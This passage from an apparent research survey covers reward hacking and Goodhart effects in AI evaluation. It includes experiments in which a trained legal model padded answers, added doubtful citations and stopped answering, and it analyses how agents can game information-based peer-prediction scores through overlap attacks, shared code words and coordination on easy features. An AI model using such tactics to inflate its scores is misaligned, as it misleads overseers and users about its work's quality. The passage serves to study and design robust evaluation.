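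Quality has fallen in experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues report that Gao and others showed this in 2023, when performance on the true goal started to decline after training moved a model too far from the original. Light-tailed errors that are unrelated to quality wouldn't produce this decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models, used in the 2023 experiment, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

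Gans's example fits that explanation. The errors for A, B and C are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, so the score overrates only C, the worst answer. Wang and colleagues suggest this might be common because a score reduces many aspects of quality to one number, which tends to reflect features that are easy to recognise, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. These features are also easier to produce than sound reasoning. They call reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising against such a score, which goes too far. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same mark, training does not push the model to replace the valid proof unless the fabricated one is easier to find or scores slightly higher in some other way.

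A score that is right on average can still fail to pick out the best answers. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is exact for unusually good and unusually bad answers, and noisy but unbiased for ordinary answers, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Very high scores then nearly always belong to ordinary answers whose scores were raised by large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected answers tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because better ordinary answers need smaller errors to pass, but either way strict selection no longer finds the excellent answers.

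El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. Their score has an average error of zero and the same error variance at every level of quality, so it would pass two natural tests of fairness. Its only flaw is that very large errors are slightly more common for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, these errors increasingly determine who is selected, and the average quality of those selected falls without limit.

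Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes by where average quality ends up. With no Goodhart effect, quality goes to its maximum and the score stays informative. In the benign case, quality still goes to its maximum, but the correlation between score and quality among those selected shrinks to zero. In the weak case, quality stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it goes to its minimum. This definition of "strong" is narrower than the one in El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), which required only a negative correlation. When errors are independent and heavy-tailed, quality rises and then returns to its starting level, which is strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one, even though quality falls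 from its peak.

| Quality and error | Average quality under ever stricter selection | Label in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality has a heavier tail than the error, and they are independent | Keeps rising | None |
| Both normal and independent | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Quality has an upper limit, and the error is exponential and independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| The error has a much heavier tail than quality, and they are independent | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Weak |
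| The error is heavy-tailed and largest for bad candidates | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between quality and error makes little difference when the two are jointly normal. If quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the average quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, this is 0.8m, so average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

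The result requires quality to vary more than the error does. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, and quality gets worse as selection gets stricter. But score and quality are then negatively correlated from the start, which a small test would reveal. Under joint normality, a score can't follow the more deceptive pattern of working at first and doing harm later, because the relationship between score and quality is a single straight line.

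In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for lower-quality items. Quality averages 1 before selection. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², average quality is about 0.0001 among items that score above 100. If it falls as 1/x³, so that huge errors are rarer, average quality is about 0.000001. Thinner tails therefore do more damage here, the reverse of what happens when errors are independent of quality. This reversal depends on the particular distribution they chose, but it shows that the tail of the error can't predict the outcome without knowing which items get the large errors.

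Such dependence can arise from one wrong assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content, asks whether the user wants more or less of some property, and adjusts. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has already shown. The score was the satisfaction predicted by a model of the user that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 and an actual satisfaction of 986, less than 2 per cent of the 56,539 that the best version achieved. The simulation is very simple, and they don't present it as evidence about real platforms.

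### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They then tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
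|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The trained model's accuracy fell entirely because it answered fewer questions, with the share it answered dropping by 79.1 percentage points. If it had been right as often as before when it did answer, it would have got 6.1 per cent of all questions right, close to the actual 7.2 per cent.

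The rise of 10.2 points in accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept or improved its legal ability. The trained model's accuracy rests on about 35 answers, and Sahoo and Shenk give it a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 79 per cent. The mix of questions also changed, with just over half of those answers coming from two of the 16 tasks. On the same mix of tasks, the untrained model would have been right about 59 per cent of the time when it answered, so the change in mix accounts for roughly three of the ten points. The rest amounts to two or three extra correct answers. In a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2 to 20 per cent, but the trained model answered only five.

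The experiment couldn't have detected much loss of ability, because the untrained model was right on only 55.6 per cent of the yes-or-no questions it answered, and guessing gets about half right.

The answers may be missing because the model learned not to commit itself, as the phrase "strategic abstention" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Or the model may have reached the length limit first. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and told the model to put its answer at the end, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the limit. Responses averaged about 250 tokens in the second half of training and exactly 256 at the end, so many may have stopped before the answer.

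Sahoo and Shenk accept that they can't separate these explanations. They offer a proof that never answering is an optimal response to the reward, but it gives little support to the idea that the model abstains deliberately. The proof assumes that a long response can earn the same reward with or without an answer, so abstaining has an advantage only over short answers. The token limit favours leaving the answer out even of long responses, because the words "Answer: Yes" come last and take up space that padding could fill. Retesting the trained model with a higher limit would show how many answers return.

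Under either explanation, users got far fewer correct answers while the score rose, so this is a case of degradation. If a higher limit restored the correct answers, the remaining damage would be mostly padding and doubtful citations. For readers who skip to the end, that would be closer to falsification.

Early training resembles the falling half of the pattern from 2023. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy in the smaller test fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Accuracy did not rise first, and the correlation between reward and correctness stayed close to zero throughout training, so there was no early stage in which the score tracked quality. The experiment is therefore good evidence about rewards based only on style, but weaker evidence about reward models trained on human preferences, which usually do track quality at first. It also covers only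 one model and one training run.

A warning metric that Sahoo and Shenk designed also failed. It was meant to show when responses looked more expert than they were, but it depended almost entirely on length, the feature that training had increased most. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the metric no longer separated good responses from bad ones. Their citation check was too lenient. All 12 case names they extracted in the smaller test had a plausible form, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times and which the model had probably memorised as a pattern. Only a search in a legal database could show which cases were real.

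Sahoo and Shenk propose several repairs but haven't tested them. Developers could ask for the answer first, stop rewarding length before the limit, or deduct points for a missing answer. They could also reward correctness, but a small reward wouldn't be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under Sahoo and Shenk's reward, while the padded responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A correct answer would have to add more than 2 points for a short, correct response to match the padded ones.

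## Estimating shared information, and how such scores did in tests

When no correct answer is available, an evaluator can pay agents by comparing their reports with one another, which researchers call peer prediction. An information-based score pays an agent for the mutual information between its report and a peer's, meaning how much knowing one report tells about the other. This is zero if the reports are independent. An agent can post-process its report, which means changing it using only the report itself and private randomness. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, post-processing can't increase the mutual information with the peer's report, so an agent paid for the exact amount could lose money by distorting its report in this way but couldn't gain any.

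In practice the evaluator has to base payment on an estimate, because calculating the exact amount would require the probability of every possible pair of reports. The estimate can rise while the true value falls, and the agent can then earn more by gaming the score.

### Two ways to estimate it

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose a score called TVD-MI, which measures shared information by total variation distance. The evaluator estimates it from pairs of reports. A real pair is two agents' reports on the same source, such as two reviews of one paper, and a shuffled pair is two reports on different sources. A language model called the critic reads each pair, without the source, and judges whether both reports come from the same one. The evaluator then calculates

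score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of real pairs that the critic labels real, and the true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels shuffled. If it correctly labels 90 of 100 real pairs and 85 of 100 shuffled ones, the score is 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. A critic that labels every pair real gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

This works because of how total variation distance is defined. Any rule that sorts pairs into two groups puts some share of the real pairs and some share of the shuffled pairs in the first group. The distance is the largest gap between those shares that any rule can produce. The critic's answers are one such rule, and the score is its gap. A perfect critic's score would match the true TVD-MI, and any other fixed critic's score is too low on average.

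Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, estimate Shannon information instead, the standard form of mutual information, which is based on logarithms of probabilities. Their score, GEM, measures how much a candidate report helps a language model to predict a reference report, which needn't be correct or even especially good. The model goes through the reference token by token and gives the probability of each token given those before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The evaluator does this with the candidate in the prompt and again without it, and the score is

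log P(reference given candidate) − log P(reference).

Suppose a reference has four tokens, to which the model alone gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. With the candidate in the prompt, they become 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.0005 and 0.02, so the candidate makes the reference 40 times as likely and scores ln 40, or about 3.7 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

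Two reviews can also help predict each other because they share a style, so GEM first has a language model rewrite both in a standard form. A variant, GEM-S, includes the paper's abstract in both prompts, so a reviewer gets little credit for repeating it. GEM needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't supply, whereas TVD-MI needs only the critic's answer.

GEM's estimate of shared information can be too high or too low because it subtracts one uncertainty from another, and a model's imperfect predictions overstate both. McAllester and Stratos (2018) study estimates of this type in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. For example, a generic review that would fit any paper might still show the model what kind of text to expect. This would make the reference easier to predict, and GEM would count the improvement as shared information even though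 the review revealed nothing about the paper.

### How much an agent can gain from the error

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, derive a limit on what gaming can earn. Let I be the true mutual information between an honest report and the reference, and I′ the true value after gaming, so the inequality gives I′ ≤ I. If the expected score is never more than ε from the true value, then

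expected score after gaming ≤ I′ + ε ≤ I + ε ≤ expected honest score + 2ε.

Gaming can therefore raise the expected score by at most 2ε, and any gaming that destroys more than 2ε of true information lowers the expected score. Suppose ε is 0.05. An honest report with a true value of 0.80 might score 0.75, and a gamed version with a true value of 0.72 might score 0.77. The agent's score rises by 0.02 while the report loses 0.08 of true information. If the gamed version had a true value below 0.70, it would score less than the honest report's 0.75.

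The error has to stay within ε for every kind of gaming the agent can use. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition, because a gamed report may look unlike anything the scoring model handles well. Measuring ε directly would also require the true mutual information, which the evaluator doesn't have.

For these two estimators, however, the derivation needs only a weaker condition, which limits how far the score overstates the value of gamed reports and how far it understates the value of honest ones. The expected score from a fixed TVD-MI critic never exceeds the true value. If honest reports have a true value of 0.80 and score 0.75, post-processing them cannot raise the expected score above 0.80, however strange the resulting reports look.

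GEM has a similar property. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that if one candidate's reports are a noisier version of another's, then with enough data the noisier candidate can't outscore the other by more than ε, an upper bound on the model's error in predicting references from the better candidate's reports. The proof doesn't require the model to predict accurately from the noisier reports. The model's error in predicting references without either candidate's reports is the same in both scores, so it cancels when they are compared.

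An agent that gains by post-processing has therefore made some of its information easier for the scoring model to detect. A reviewer who tidies a confusing review does this harmlessly. An agent could also delete useful detail and make the rest easier to detect, as in the example where information falls by 0.08 and the score rises. How much an agent can gain this way depends on how much information the scoring model misses in honest reports.

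### What a small sample can certify

The scores described so far are long-run averages, but an evaluator has a limited number of reports. Robertson and Koyejo ask how much information an evaluator could certify from such a sample. Certifying a value means showing with high confidence that the true information exceeds it, whatever distribution the reports come from. Their theorem extends a result by McAllester and Stratos from Shannon information to f-mutual information, a family of measures that includes both Shannon information and TVD-MI. Each measure has its own convex function f. If t is how many times as likely a pair of reports is among real pairs as among shuffled ones, the measure is the average of f(t) over shuffled pairs.

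Suppose a method may certify too much with probability at most δ. With N pairs of reports, and for any whole number k, the value it certifies will, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, be no higher than

f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) f(0), where M = 2kN².

With N = 100 and k = 10, M is 200,000. For Shannon information, f(t) is t ln t and the ceiling is ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats. For TVD-MI, f(t) is ½|t − 1| and the ceiling is 1 − 1/200,000.

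The proof compares two distributions that look the same in a small sample. In the first, the reports have an enormous range of possibilities. The second keeps the 100,000 most common pairs of reports and replaces all the rarer ones with another 100,000 equally likely pairs. It has only 200,000 possible pairs, so its Shannon information can't exceed ln 200,000. In a sample of 100, the chance that any pair outside the 100,000 that were kept appears twice is below 5 per cent under either distribution. If none does, an evaluator who sees only how often each pair occurs can't tell the distributions apart, and so can't safely certify more information under one than under the other.

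The Shannon ceiling rises slowly, by about 1.4 nats each time the sample doubles. Reaching 20 nats takes about 4,900 pairs, and reaching 30 takes about 730,000. McAllester and Stratos point out that the true information can be hundreds of bits, far more than anyone could certify with a feasible sample.

The theorem's ceiling for TVD-MI, just below 1, rules out almost nothing, because TVD-MI can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem also doesn't supply a method that gets near the ceiling. For free text, there may be no such method among those it covers, because they use only how often reports repeat, not what the reports contain. If all 100 pairs consist of different reports, the counts are the same whether the paired reports are closely related or independent, so such a method can't certify any shared information by either measure.

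The critic can do better because it reads the reports. Its rates settle quickly as the sample grows, since each answer counts as either right or wrong, and this is a better argument for TVD-MI than the ceiling. With 100 real and 100 shuffled pairs, all independent, a measured score of 0.75 gives 95 per cent confidence that the true TVD-MI is at least 0.58, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages.

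The ceiling also doesn't limit how far an attacker can raise a score or change a ranking. The "adversary" in the proof is a distribution that the evaluator can't rule out, whereas a real attacker changes reports. The theorem doesn't show that GEM is easy to attack either, because the ceiling applies only to guaranteed values and GEM is an estimate with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos recommend such estimates for measuring large amounts of information.

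### Tests in ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo tested the scores on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of scientific peer reviews. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate about 30 agents, each with its own instructions. Good-faith agents did the task accurately or in an unusual style, while problematic agents distorted the content or made little effort.

The measure of success was the effect size, the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Robertson and Koyejo give mean effect sizes of 1.87 for a Shannon estimate calculated much as in GEM, 2.70 for GPPM and 5.20 for TVD-MI. (GPPM rewards a report for how well it predicts a peer's report, but doesn't subtract what the model could have predicted without it.) Averaging their results for the ten domains gives slightly different means but the same order.

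| Score | Mean of the ten domains | Peer review | Domains above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon estimate | 1.97 | 0.68 | 10 |
| GPPM | 2.42 | 0.73 | 10 |
| TVD-MI | 5.31 | 1.82 | 10 |
| LLM judge with the source | 3.51 | 0.26 | 9 |
| LLM judge without the source | 0.29 | −1.69 | 4 |
| Word overlap with a reference | 0.58 | −0.12 | 6 |

The judge and the TVD-MI critic were both GPT-4o-mini, but they were asked different questions. The judge had to pick the better of two peer reviews without seeing the paper, and it tended to prefer the problematic ones. The critic had to say whether two reviews had the same source, also without the paper, and its answers separated the problematic reviews from the others fairly well. A judge that could see the source did much better, and on average it beat both scores based on log-probabilities.

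These comparisons treat the agents' instructions as a measure of quality. A translation in words a child could understand counts as low effort, while one in the style of the year 2200 counts as good faith. Robertson and Koyejo grouped the strategies by whether they were meant to preserve information, so the results are good evidence that the scores detect lost information but weaker evidence that they measure quality.

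The scores are also much noisier for single pairs. Robertson and Koyejo measured this by AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of faithful reports scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic report. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 in translation and summarisation, where guessing would give 0.5, so roughly one comparison in four came out wrong. If an agent were paid for a single comparison, its pay would depend heavily on luck, though averaging over many peers would reduce this.

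In peer review, TVD-MI had an AUC of only 0.544, and the other two information-based scores fell below 0.5. Robertson and Koyejo blame compression, since a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper. The scores worked best at moderate compression, around 10 to 1, and less well at both extremes. Before the study, Robertson and Koyejo had predicted that the scores would get steadily worse as compression increased. They added the AUC test to their plan later.

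They repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3 70B as both critic and judge. The judge with the source beat TVD-MI in both domains they tried, with effect sizes of 4.74 against 1.85 for literary translation and 9.68 against 6.71 for medical summaries. These were also the only two domains where it had beaten TVD-MI in the main study. The replication confirms that a judge with the source can do better, but it doesn't show that TVD-MI would lose its lead in the other domains if Llama did the scoring.

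### Four changes to the surface of the text

Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit stories in four ways that preserved the meaning. They changed the case of every fifth character, added formatting tags, padded the text with a fixed string of Xs, or inserted short codes at regular intervals.

| Change | TVD-MI score | TVD-MI effect size | TVD-MI AUC | AUC of judge with the source |
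|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Case | +0.070 | −2.26 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Tags | +0.077 | −1.34 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Padding | +0.029 | −0.44 | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Codes | +0.113 | −1.90 | 0.714 | 0.536 |

The TVD-MI score rose every time, although the small rise from padding could be due to chance. Changing the case of letters can't add information about a story, so if the shuffled pairs were changed the same way, the critic must have missed some of the information in the original summaries. The tags and codes are harder to interpret because they came from hashes, which are short strings computed from other text. If that text was the story, two summaries of it would carry the same code, which would increase the information they share.

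On average, TVD-MI's effect size fell by 1.48 from 7.23, or about a fifth. The effect size for the judge with the source fell by 0.77 from 2.70, or over a quarter. For the judge without the source, it fell by 0.10, but it started at 0.05, so there was almost no effect to lose. TVD-MI's AUC stayed above 0.70 throughout and higher than both judges' AUCs.

Robertson and Koyejo expected scores with a bounded f, such as TVD-MI, to hold up better than those based on logarithms. The Shannon estimate did lose more, at 2.05, but GPPM also uses logarithms and lost only 0.19, so the results don't clearly support the idea that a bounded f makes a score robust. The changes were also mechanical, with no agent trying to maximize its score.

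### Tests on seven datasets

The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues compares more scores on three datasets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of the seven include human ratings of each report. The paper also introduces a statement-level version of TVD-MI. A language model splits the reference into separate claims, and the critic judges whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of these claims that the candidate supports, minus the share of claims it supports from references for unrelated tasks. If a review supports 5 of the 8 claims in its own reference and 1 of 10 in unrelated ones, it scores 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.525.

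Xu and colleagues tested each score in two ways besides checking its correlation with human ratings. In a degradation test, they removed or corrupted content, for example by deleting every other sentence, and a score passed if it fell significantly. In a manipulation test, they changed the text without adding content, for example by rephrasing it, adding empty filler or making every claim more extreme, and a score failed if it rose significantly.

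| Score | Average correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level TVD-MI | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |

The correlations are averages over the four rated datasets. LLM judges agreed best with people on ordinary text but were easily manipulated. Older measures of word overlap did poorly on both peer-grading datasets and sometimes ranked reports backwards; ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.24 on one of the two datasets.

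The choice of model doesn't explain the difference in robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it judged quality directly, but none when it served as critic in either version of TVD-MI. Robertson and Koyejo likewise found that GPT-4o-mini did better when they asked it about shared sources.

Plain TVD-MI passed all 30 manipulation tests, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a score that gave every report the same number would also pass, and TVD-MI often didn't change when it should have. On medical answers, cutting the text to about a tenth of its length raised TVD-MI by 0.34 standard deviations. Cutting can't add information, so the critic must have failed to detect some of the information in the full answers, and an agent could have gamed the score just by writing less. The evidence of robustness is stronger for the statement-level version, which resisted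 manipulation and also detected most of the degradation.

Such results depend heavily on the manipulations chosen, as GEM's record shows. In the 2024 study, neither filler nor rephrasing raised its score significantly. In 2026, five of its seven failures came from one set of conference reviews, and rephrasing was among them. The new instructions let the rewriting model reorganise a review, which may have made its content easier to match with the reference. Rephrasing raised GEM's score by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini.

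Some of the judges' failures may not be mistakes. Across the four judges, filler raised the score in only 7 of 28 tests, while rephrasing raised it in 22 of 28. Readers also value clear writing, so a rephrased report could deserve its higher score. Judges also gave higher scores in 54 of 64 tests after a change in tone, such as hedging or exaggerating every claim, and those increases are harder to defend.

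The same doubt applies to one of the degradation tests, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new report from limited material. For medical questions, that material was just the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the new answers 1.18 standard deviations above the originals. Xu and colleagues treat this as an error, but some of the new answers may have been better. All three of the statement-level version's failures were also on this test.

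### Reversed opinions

In the peer-review datasets, Xu and colleagues also reversed each review's verdict, for instance from accept to reject, while keeping its topic and structure. Plain TVD-MI failed to detect the reversal in two of the three datasets. This is unsurprising, since a hostile review and a friendly one can be about the same paper. GEM and the statement-level version detected it in all three.

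A perfect estimate of mutual information might also have failed. Reversing every verdict loses no information, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. The statement-level version penalises the reversal because its critic gives credit only for claims that the candidate supports, so in this case being further from true mutual information makes the score more useful.

How a score treats individual reports can matter even when its average is right. Xu and colleagues tried two formulas whose averages both estimate TVD-MI, using the same model and the same division into claims. On one peer-grading dataset, the first formula's scores had a correlation of +0.47 with human ratings, and the second's had a correlation of −0.40. The second formula measures how far a report moves the reference's probability in either direction, so a report that makes the reference less likely can score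 well.

### Scoring without a peer

All these scores compare one agent's report with another's, so the other agent's errors make the report seem less informative than it is. If two agents report a fair coin flip and each is right 90 per cent of the time, each report carries 0.37 nats of information about the coin, but the two reports share only 0.22 nats. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the other agent with repeated runs of the same agent, which is practical for a program whose answers vary from run to run.

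The procedure starts with one report on a task. The agent then runs repeatedly on the same task until it produces a report that a critic counts as the same as the first. It also runs on freshly drawn tasks until one of those reports matches the first. If the first report is specific to its task, a match should take few runs on that task and many on others.

If the first match comes on run s for the same task and on run t for fresh tasks, the payment is H(t − 1) − H(s − 1), where H(n) = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. If s = 1 and t = 5, the payment is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08. If s = 5 and t = 1, it is about −2.08.

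If each run matches with probability p, the average of H(wait − 1) is exactly −ln p. The expected payment is therefore ln(q/p), where q is the chance of a match on the same task and p is the chance on a fresh one. GEM uses a language model to estimate a log ratio of the same kind, but this formula's average payment equals its log ratio exactly and requires neither a model of the text nor a correct answer for comparison.

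What the payment measures exactly is the information that survives the critic's grouping. By deciding which reports count as the same, the critic in effect gives each report a label. If X is the task, Y the report and A its label, then

I(X;Y) = I(X;A) + I(X;Y|A).

The last term is the information the critic discards, which is whatever the report still reveals about the task once the report's label is known. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of task and each report correctly names the kind, so that it carries ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about the task. A critic that merges the four names into two pairs discards half of this, or 0.69 nats. A critic that merges only reports with the same meaning in different words discards nothing. Robertson gives the agent and the critic the same payment, so the critic also loses money if it merges reports that differ in a useful way.

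An agent that reversed all its verdicts would lose nothing under this scheme, because its later reports would be reversed too. In a separate example with two agents, Robertson shows that the evaluator can penalise reversal by fixing the critic in advance. Both agents see the same fair coin flip, and the critic rewards agreement. If one agent reverses its reports, the payment falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If the evaluator chooses the best critic again after the reversal, that critic rewards disagreement and the payment returns to 1.25.

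Calculating a single payment can take many repeated runs. With m possible labels, the average number of runs is at most 2m + 1, so 1,000 labels could take about 2,000 runs. If every wording had its own label, long texts would almost never match, so the critic has to group reports, and do so consistently. If it matches one report with a second and the second with a third, it must also match the first with the third, or the payment is zero. A language model comparing two texts at a time could easily break this rule.

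Robertson also describes a version that usually needs fewer runs. It pays −1 if the first repeat on the same task doesn't match, and otherwise pays the number of fresh-task runs that fail before one matches. These payments can vary greatly when a label is rare. Both versions assume that the agent doesn't change its behaviour as the runs accumulate. An agent that remembered its earlier answer could repeat it whenever the task came up again, and would be paid as if the match reflected information about the task. Robertson checked the main proofs with proof-verification software but reports no experiments, so it isn't known how well a language model would do as the critic.

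## Where shared information and quality come apart

Even a perfect estimate of shared information wouldn't guarantee that gaming reduces an agent's pay. A score based on shared information discourages gaming that lowers quality only under three other assumptions, each of which fails for some tasks: that the agent can only post-process its report, using nothing but the report and its own private randomness; that a report with more information is a better report; and that the agent cares only about its pay.

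### Adding what a peer is likely to mention

The data processing inequality protects a score only against changes made from the report alone. Xu and colleagues specify that whoever alters the report must not look at the reference or draw further information from the task. An honest summary leaves out most of what its writer read, so a writer who wants a higher score can go back to the article for details that a peer will probably mention too. This overlap attack increases the information the two summaries share, whether or not readers want those details. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that such attacks fall outside post-processing and that they didn't test agents who adapt their reports in this way.

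Suppose agents summarise articles about council decisions. The council approves half of the plans and rejects the other half, and each agent reports the decision correctly 90 per cent of the time. Each article also carries the byline of one of ten reporters, who all write the same number of articles, and the agents never get the byline wrong. The peer's summary gives both the decision and the byline.

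| The agent's summary contains | TVD-MI | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 0.32 | 0.22 nats |
| The byline | 0.90 | 2.30 nats |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.52 nats |

Adding the byline nearly triples an agent's TVD-MI and adds a few words the reader doesn't need, which is close to falsification. The agent can then drop the decision without lowering its score. Two summaries with the same byline are more likely to be a real pair than a shuffled one even if their decisions differ, so the decisions never change the critic's best answer. A score based on Shannon information would still reward the decision, but it would reward the byline ten times as much.

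Shuffled pairs protect the evaluator against padding that suits every task. Praise such as "a clear and timely article" matches reports on other articles just as well, so it adds nothing to the score. Shuffled pairs don't help with bylines, because a byline distinguishes one article from most others.

### Agreement that didn't come from the source

Post-processing can use randomness private to each agent, but not randomness the agents share. Suppose two reviewers share a list that assigns one of 100 code words to each paper at random, and both put the code word in their reviews. The code words always match when the reviews are of the same paper and match once in 100 times when they are of different papers, so the TVD-MI is 0.99 even if neither reviewer has read a paper. Putting the same code word in every review would not raise the score.

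Similarly, an agent who copies the peer's report submits the same information as the peer but may have learned nothing from the source. An evaluator can prevent copying by hiding every report until all are in, but agents can still bring the same list.

Two AI agents can also agree on something false without communicating. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same column of a table. Their reports can still be independent given the paper, as Xu and colleagues require, so the shared mistake counts as genuine shared information about the paper.

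### Coordinating on what is easiest to see

Agents can coordinate without a secret list if the item they are evaluating has features that are easy to agree on. Earlier researchers in peer prediction assumed that each agent learns only one thing about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student who glances at an essay knows its length, formatting and rough number of grammatical errors. Students can coordinate on any of these without reading the essay.

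Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, work through an example in which ten evaluators judge essays. Half of the essays are good and half are bad. The writing is good in 80 per cent of the good essays and 20 per cent of the bad ones, and length is unrelated to both quality and writing. Evaluators always judge the length correctly, but they judge the writing correctly 90 per cent of the time and the quality 70 per cent.

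Two evaluators therefore always agree on length, which gives them 0.693 nats of shared information. They agree about the writing 82 per cent of the time and share 0.222 nats. They agree about quality only 58 per cent of the time, and those judgements, taken alone, share about 0.013 nats. So an evaluator who reports quality, the one thing the teacher wants to know, earns about a fiftieth as much as one who reports length.

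Judging quality also takes the most effort. Two of the ten evaluators are quick and the other eight are slow.

| What the evaluator reports | Information shared with a full report | Effort, if quick | Effort, if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.693 nats | 1 | 1 |
| Length and writing | 0.919 nats | 2 | 4 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.931 nats | 5 | 10 |

Going from writing to quality adds 0.0115 nats of information and takes a quick evaluator 3 more units of effort. To make that worthwhile, a teacher who paid the same rate for all information would have to pay about 261 units per nat. Each quick evaluator would then earn about 243 units. The slow ones would stop at writing and earn about 240 each, if the teacher compared them with someone who reported everything. The teacher would pay about 2,400 units in total, nearly all of it for length and writing.

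Gao and colleagues prove that no way of comparing reports solves this in general if the evaluator must use it without knowing in advance how the agents' information is distributed. Suppose a scheme pays at least as well for agreement on one kind of information as for agreement on another. In some possible class of students, the first kind is length and the second is quality, and an evaluator who sees only the reports can't tell whether they came from that class. If judging quality takes effort and noticing length doesn't, every student in that class is better off when they all report length.

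By their theorem, this can happen under any such scheme, but it need not happen in every class. Careful grading can still earn the most if careful graders agree with one another closely enough to make up for the effort. They may agree that closely on arithmetic, but are less likely to on essays.

### Checking some reports against a trusted evaluator

A teacher can break up this kind of coordination by having a teaching assistant grade some of the essays. Jurca and Faltings had already proposed combining such checks with peer prediction, so that a student's reward depends on the assistant's grade if there is one and on another student's grade otherwise. Gao and colleagues ask whether the peer comparison works better than paying a fixed amount for every unchecked essay.

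Suppose half the essays pass, and students who grade carefully agree with the assistant and with one another 80 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a match, minus the 0.5 that a student would expect by chance, so careful grading earns 0.3 on average. It takes effort equivalent to 0.06 of reward. Students could instead pass the odd-numbered essays and fail the rest. They would then always agree with one another and earn 0.5 for no effort, but they would earn nothing on average when their grades were compared with the assistant's.

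If unchecked essays earn a fixed payment, a student gains 0.3 from careful grading when the assistant checks the essay and nothing otherwise. It is worth the effort once the assistant checks 20 per cent of essays, whatever the other students do. If the teacher instead compares students with one another, careful grading earns 0.24 after effort, while the odd-number rule earns 0.5 on every unchecked essay. All the students would then prefer the odd-number rule unless the assistant checked at least 52 per cent of essays.

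| Reward for a match | Checks needed, fixed payment otherwise | Checks needed, peer comparison otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | At least 52% |
| 2 | 10% | At least 46% |
| 10 | 2% | At least 41% |

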